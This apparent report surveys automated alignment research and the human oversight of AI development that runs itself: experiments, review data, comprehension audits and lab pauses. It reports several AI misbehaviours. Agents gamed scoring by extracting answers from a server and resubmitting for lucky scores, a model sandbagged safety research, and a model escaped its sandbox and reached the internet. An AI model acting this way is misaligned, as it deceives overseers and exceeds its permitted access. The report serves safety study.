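- On programming problems, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also grouped programs by which AI model had written them and worked out which groups were usually right.
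- Agents trained with many random seeds (the starting numbers that make each run slightly different), kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next.
- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent would submit its predictions twice, changing only one of them, and see which version scored higher. It did this for the five questions it was least sure about.

With this last trick, an agent could learn the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions in 1,001 submissions. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any looser limit, they budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

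The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. More standard testing would not have been enough to catch them, because the shortcuts in mathematics and programming also worked on test questions of a different type or difficulty. Somebody had to know how a method worked and what the experiment was for to recognise it as a shortcut. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new tricks, so the team used only the chat task for the search and kept the other two for testing finished methods. Anthropic concluded that people need to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

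### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a more tightly controlled loop that August. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to stop misbehaving in one of ten ways. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, repeating four steps:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard, picks a method, and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
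2. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the paper describes the code accurately.
3. The agent's program trains the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate evaluator scores the model and posts the result.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that training had closed, (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline). It then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. If it closes nothing on the third, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on the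 others.

The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with these results for the best methods:

| Alignment failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
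| Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% |

A model that refuses every request never complies with a disguised harmful one, but it is also useless. The evaluator therefore tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. It disqualified a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores was entirely below the original model's interval. This limit is loose because, with 200 questions and a score near 70%, each interval extends more than six points either way. A score therefore has to drop by almost 13 points before the method is disqualified.

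Many methods used up most of that allowance. In the blog version of the study, Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following declined for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The winning method against reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. In the first abstract, they described the agents as "preserving general capability". In the later version, they changed this to "largely preserving" and removed "Reliably" from the title.

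The improvements in behaviour carried over to new tests. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They mostly held in Petri, a test in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and talks to the model for up to five turns.

Some of the hidden benchmarks closely resembled the visible ones. For example, the hidden test for power seeking used different games from the same collection. Petri is more independent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so it may have shared blind spots with the Claude agents whose methods it was testing.

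After each run, a monitor searched the agents' records for cheating. It found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, and none was a method the researchers reported as a winner. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents imitated the format of the tests or disguised a plan that the rules didn't allow. The true number may be higher, since the monitor could count only the cheating it recognised. Chen and colleagues also say that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

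In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is an encouraging sign that one generation of models could help align the next. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score directly, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

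### Twenty-eight researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best method did 20% better on deception.

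The people had one attempt each and never saw a score, which was a severe handicap. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero. A researcher who could have tested an idea once might have improved its result on the benchmark that lowered its score.

The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points above average. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. The agents' low cost makes this attractive. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the computing for training, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents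 could therefore work for two days for less than it would cost to have a researcher spend eight hours on one idea.

The agents reached similar scores in 30 runs where they were given a human idea to start from and 30 where they were not. But both groups had a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people, and they relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published approach. Removing the survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this was a single run. It is unclear how well the agents would do without earlier human ideas.

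### Research without a score

Both loops had a number to raise. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, explained in 2025 why this matters. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people can judge it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved. Carlsmith's examples include reducing sycophancy and improving weak-to-strong generalisation, so both of Anthropic's experiments belong here.
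- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether an explanation fits the data. This takes judgement, but new experiments or mathematical proofs can settle many disagreements.
- In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Philosophy is a typical case, and so is deciding whether a plan for controlling superintelligence makes sense.

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a weak one of judging conceptual research. He expects much alignment research to resemble normal science. But he thinks a safe path to superintelligence will probably need conceptual work, such as combining many kinds of evidence into an estimate of how dangerous a model is.

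In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, including Irving, argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong estimate of this kind, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They are most worried about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge wrongly in consistent ways.

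On such tasks, training to please reviewers removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and training removes 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. Ten obvious and nine subtle errors remain. The work is much better, but the share of errors that are subtle has risen from 9% to almost half.

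Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Agents with the same weights and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes make it hard to add up evidence. Suppose ten papers each find a result that is twice as likely if the next model is safe as if it is scheming, meaning secretly working towards a goal of its own. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming model would produce the same results as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 17%. Even if each paper's uncertainty were reported carefully and honestly, treating the papers as independent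 would make the estimate too low by a factor of about 170. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate and amplification have no good way to combine uncertain evidence of this kind.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment research an error might come to light only after a company had released a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues also warn about agents that design their own measurements, because a flaw in a measurement would affect all the research that optimises for it.

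Chen and colleagues think their experiment largely avoids these dangers, because benchmarks chosen beforehand decided whether a method worked. That seems right for choosing the winning method. But people still had to judge, with no score available, whether the benchmarks measured deception or sycophancy as it would appear in real use.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

The usual reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that people can judge research they couldn't have produced. Jan Leike, who later took part in the April experiment, made this case in 2022 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, while working on alignment at OpenAI. He argued that anyone can see who won a football match, and that comparing two smartphones is much easier than building one. His best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing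 it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since they may share prejudices.

Leike also argued that if alignment research were as hard to judge as to produce, a person who solved the problem could never convince anybody else. Carlsmith replies that people who judge a colleague's work usually have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right, but have less reason to think this about an AI agent. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) notes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research.

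Leike conceded that work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge, and that rewriting a program could be easier than finding a flaw someone had hidden in it. Even when a critic points out faults, confirming that none remain can mean checking everything.

The April experiment mostly supports Leike. The researchers spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken, and they recognised the tricks when they saw them. But they had not foreseen any of those tricks when they designed the score. In August, too, the scores were easy to compute, but deciding how much lost ability was acceptable took judgement.

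Three runs at Arcadia Impact, a group that studies automated alignment research, were harder to judge. In these runs, described in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, teams of four to six Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. In the first run, the agents taught a model new concepts, and a researcher who knew the task well reported that everything had gone smoothly. The group then copied the agents' conversations partway through and asked the copies what they were trying to do. One answered openly that it was submitting near-duplicates in the hope of a lucky score. The researcher had missed that the agent did this more than ten times in a row.

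The most open-ended task went worst. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post, which AI judges scored. They soon noticed that the same text could score 3.0 or 5.75, and kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. When the researchers told them to try something new, they made small edits and went back to resubmitting. The researchers had fixed the post's conclusion in advance, which may have encouraged this behaviour.

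In the best run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the score could no longer measure their progress. They then designed harder tests for themselves and produced a useful result. This counts slightly against Bowkis and colleagues' worry about agents that choose their own measurements. However, the agents' reports became so full of private jargon that the researchers had trouble checking what the agents had done.

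Carlsmith hopes that research with a clear score can help people judge research without one. Agents could run thousands of experiments on oversight methods, and people could use the best ones to check conceptual work. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly for this reason, since a method that worked in every field could train agents to assess research plans. A method that scores 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programs does not yet work in every field.

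Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. both suggest planting errors in research and measuring how many reviewers find with AI help. This would give oversight itself a score that agents could work to raise. People would still have to judge whether the planted errors resemble the ones that agents make on their own.

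## Keeping people informed and able to stop AI development that runs itself

The agents in Anthropic's two experiments worked on problems people had set, and their work ended when the experiments did. A company that uses similar agents to build its next model is running a much larger loop with no natural end. Its staff need to understand the work well enough to notice when something is wrong, and they need a way to stop the loop.

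### Drexler's three roles for people

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people can oversee automated AI research without slowing it down. He distinguished three roles:

- **Participation** means acting inside the loop, for example by approving each change to the code before it takes effect.
- **Guidance** means setting objectives and assessing results, for example by testing how well a new component works in practice.
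- **Monitoring** means watching how information flows, where resources go and what the finished components can do, and stepping in if something looks dangerous.

The loop waits for people only if they participate in it. Suppose an agent takes an hour to make and test a change, and a person takes three hours to approve it. If every change needs approval, the loop makes at most six changes a day, even with reviewers working around the clock. If people only read a report on the day's changes, it can make 24. But by the time anybody objects to a bad change, the loop may have built many more on top of it.

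Drexler limited this argument to basic research, such as work on algorithms, training methods and research tools. He reasoned that a loop improving only these things need not act directly on the outside world. Products do affect the world, and he expected many to need extensive human involvement. His argument therefore depends on the research loop staying cut off from the world, and on the people outside it understanding what they see.

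### What AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI raised their output about fourfold, and the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

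If reviewing an engineer's daily code once took a colleague an hour, reviewing eight times as much takes a whole working day. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Drexler predicted this kind of delay when people participate in the process, as they do when they approve each change.

Anthropic has already handed part of its code review to an automated Claude reviewer, which reads every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is an improvement, since some very good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds.

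Research is moving in the same direction. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's measurements from August 2026, in which Claude led 26% of the company's research and development and at least collaborated on more than 90%. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes a further stage in which hundreds or thousands of agents run and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". At that stage, people guide and monitor the work but take almost no part in it.

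People still choose most research directions, though models are improving at this too. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for the best model of November 2025 was 51%. Because Anthropic chose moments when people went wrong, these figures don't show that the model has better judgement overall.

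Some outsiders are unimpressed, including Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, whom Scientific American quotes as saying the big companies are jumping on a "hype train". More code doesn't guarantee faster progress, but somebody has to review it regardless, so it still strains oversight.

Monitoring can also slow development. OpenAI's new safety monitoring has a compute overhead of 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the same work now needs 20% more computing, a job that used to take 30 days takes 36 on the same machines. A company may well accept this delay, but Drexler thought monitoring need not cause one.

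### How approval becomes empty

People who monitor a loop from outside still need the knowledge they used to gain by working inside it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled, but they still have to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they need those skills most.

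Anthropic quotes an employee who has days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly, makes the problem worse. If an agent's last 200 changes were fine, reading the next one closely feels like a waste of time. Skipping that close reading usually does no harm, but it lets the rare bad change through. Making reviewers feel accountable may help. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

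A person who wants to check may also lack the skill. In 2026 Shen and Tamkin ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning a new programming library. Using AI didn't save the developers significant time on average, and it impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, all of which a reviewer needs. The result applies most directly to beginners, and an engineer who already knows a system well may lose less. But if agents keep rewriting the system, even experienced engineers have to keep relearning it.

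Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own projects, then studied how developers on Reddit discussed such work. Developers repeatedly had to keep up with what the agents had done. Some coped by giving part of the supervision to other agents, which saves effort but takes the person another step away from the code.

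This loss doesn't show up in the companies' usual figures. Anthropic's staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and the company treats this as evidence that Claude's work has improved. Better work probably explains most of the decline, but corrections would also become rarer if people stopped looking closely. The same doubt applies to Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks, which rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76%. A session counts as a success if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections, so a session with a mistake that nobody noticed could count as a success.

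### Human review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues searched public data for signs of declining attention. They studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that do prominent AI work, and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers can review before they are added to the main code. Projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests each quarter.

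The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end of the study. About 17% of pull requests in the last quarter had traces of AI use, and the true share is higher because many tools leave no trace. The researchers separated out 42 "fleet" accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter.

| Merged pull requests | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
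|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Traces of AI | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| Fleet accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

People still review most ordinary pull requests. They comment less than half as often per line, but they are not doing less work. On pull requests with no trace of AI, the monthly figures imply that total comments rose from about 18,000 to 29,000, partly because the later data include more repositories. The code in those reviews grew faster over the same period, from about 4.5 million lines a month to 15.9 million.

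A drop in comments is only weak evidence of a drop in understanding. Cleaner code needs fewer comments, and automated reviewers may now raise points that people used to raise. The difference between pull requests with and without traces of AI disappears when projects with more contributors get more weight. The steep fall for fleet accounts is partly due to new projects entering the data. In repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of fleet pull requests in June 2026. However, fleet accounts' share of all merged pull requests tripled from 5% to 15%, so more of the work now comes from the accounts that people review least.

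### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly with comprehension audits. The people responsible for a piece of research, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method, explain it to independent auditors, and development stops if they can't. Hundreds of agents may have done the work, but the people who directed them and accepted the results are still responsible for it.

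1. **Selection.** Auditors with long-term access to the company choose what to audit within a fixed budget. They pick some work at random and some because it is important or seems to have received little human attention.
2. **Preparation.** The auditors study the code, experiments and records without telling the contributors.
3. **Unaided explanation.** The contributors receive short notice of a meeting that lasts up to about 90 minutes. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or compose answers.
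4. **Grading.** At least one contributor must be able to answer for each important aspect. The team needs thorough knowledge of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and reasonable familiarity with the results. It doesn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since the whole field struggles with that. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
5. **Halt.** After a failure, the company can't release anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has filled the gap and the auditors have checked. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything and force it to roll back affected releases.

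Contributors can appeal a halt, but it continues while they do. Their managers are not allowed to punish them for a failure, so contributors have less reason to hide what they don't know.

The paper illustrates this with an invented team of five whose program tries many training settings and automatically promotes the best resulting model for other teams to use. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every pull request. An auditor asks what happens when a training run ends early, and the team leader replies that the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague then finds in the code that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, and model promotions stop until it finds out.

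This kind of stop is useful because the team knows what it has to learn before it can continue. The chain-of-thought error in Anthropic's training was a similar fault. An auditor who asked exactly what text the scoring code received might well have found it.

A small number of audits can detect a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. That is roughly 52 hours per audit combined, not counting onboarding and setting up access. The pilot would be cheap for a leading AI company, but few independent auditors have the necessary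 expertise.

Nobody has tried the method yet. If the pilot found no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13%. Bodkin and colleagues concede that they would also be unable to tell whether the staff were well informed or the test was too easy. Contributors might cram for the meeting, though short notice and follow-up questions make this difficult. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access may hesitate to fail it.

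A team can also pass with poor work. In the paper's other invented example, an engineer gets an odd test result, runs the test again under different conditions and reports only the second result. The engineer admits having no good reason to leave out the first. The team passes with recommendations because the engineer understands what happened and can discuss it. Somebody else would still have to judge the quality of the research.

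Preparing for such questions also takes time. If the audits work, staff will read more of what their agents produce. That will bring back some of the participation that Drexler considered optional, along with the delay it causes. Bodkin and colleagues worry that competition would lead companies to weaken the audits, and they consider an external mandate the strongest protection.

### Measuring the oversight gap

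A company also needs figures that cover all of its work, including the large majority that no auditor will examine. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets.

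Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check while giving staff less hands-on knowledge of it. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed records and people freed from routine tasks could spend the time on checking. These metrics would help show which effect is stronger:

| What the company measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Share of planted sabotage attempts that its oversight catches | Doesn't show how often AI systems would attempt sabotage unprompted |
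| Share of AI-produced work with faults, and how long people took to find them | Misses faults that nobody finds |
| Real incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert research | AI systems may evade detection |
| Time researchers spend reviewing AI output | Doesn't show how carefully they review it |
| AI's role in major decisions, such as starting a training run | Relies on staff's own accounts |

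The recorded fault rate can be badly misleading by itself. Suppose a company produces 1,000 pieces of work containing 100 faults, and its reviewers find 60 of them. Later it produces 3,000 pieces containing 300 faults, and the overstretched reviewers again find 60. The recorded rate has fallen from 6% to 2%, but the number of missed faults has risen from 40 to 240. Planting faults in the work would help show how many the reviewers miss. If they catch only one planted fault in five, the true rate is probably closer to 10%, provided that the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. Chan and colleagues likewise recommend using the metrics together.

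Bodkin and colleagues object that such metrics have no clear threshold at which automation has gone too far. A company could watch its oversight gap grow for years without ever having to stop. The figures could still help auditors decide which teams to question first.

### OpenAI's pauses and its 35-second halt

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the first pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company also moved resources to safety work.

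OpenAI's second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research model had gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. Because these models were still in development, both incidents count against Drexler's assumption that a research loop can stay cut off from the world.

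During the September pause, OpenAI's staff had a specific fault to investigate. They learned from it and changed the system, which is about as much as anyone can ask of a pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. The disadvantage is that the pause began only after the containment had failed.

OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

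The loop in the running example completes about 12 episodes a second, so it would complete about 400 more in 35 seconds. If people take a day to notice that something is wrong, it completes about a million before anyone gives the order to stop. As in Wiener's ataxia example, an even faster halt would make almost no difference unless someone also noticed the problem sooner. People can't learn what went wrong from a halt alone, but it gives them time to examine the model before it does anything more.

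Other stops are scheduled. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Writing one makes staff state what they believe and why, so that a reviewer can look for gaps. This works only if people understand the evidence. If agents ran the tests and drafted the argument, the safety case would be a good subject for a comprehension audit.

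Drexler expected senior people to keep control of strategic decisions like these. Such decisions rarely have to be made within seconds, so AI systems can suggest options and leave the choice to people. OpenAI's eleven-day pause supports his view. But OpenAI also says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, so this control does cause some delay.

### A waiting period before a new model helps build the next

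Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to slow down even when nothing has gone wrong. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

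Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Its wording, reproduced in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so safety researchers could presumably use the new model at once. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

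How much people learn during a wait depends on how they use it. At the rate planned for the comprehension-audit pilot, two auditors could examine about 17 contributions in 60 days but only four in 14 days. If a quarter of contributions would fail, the longer wait gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure and the shorter one a 68% chance. More auditors could improve those chances. According to the headings in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's plan also includes outside testing and evaluators with employee-like access, and those people could use the time too. But a fixed wait ends on schedule even if they haven't finished.

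For this reason, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks a laboratory should pause for as long as it takes to meet a safety standard, rather than for a fixed period, according to The Next Web. This seems better because it ties the length of the pause to what people find out. It is harder to enforce, though, because anyone can count 60 days, but deciding whether a model meets the standard takes the kind of judgement that automation is eroding. A law could reasonably require both a minimum wait and a standard.

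Several critics think the proposed waits are far too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waits using a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse.

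For example, suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. In a 60-day wait, the old model does work that the new one would have done in 40 days, so the company loses only 20 days. Six such waits, one for each generation of models, would delay the company by 120 days. Häggström also supposes six more generations in his criticism of Anthropic's 14-day promise. Even if research stopped completely during each 14-day wait, six of them would add only 84 days.

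In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he believes an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

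Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland doubts that this would be enough to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with help from AI systems. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would provide about a third of a year.
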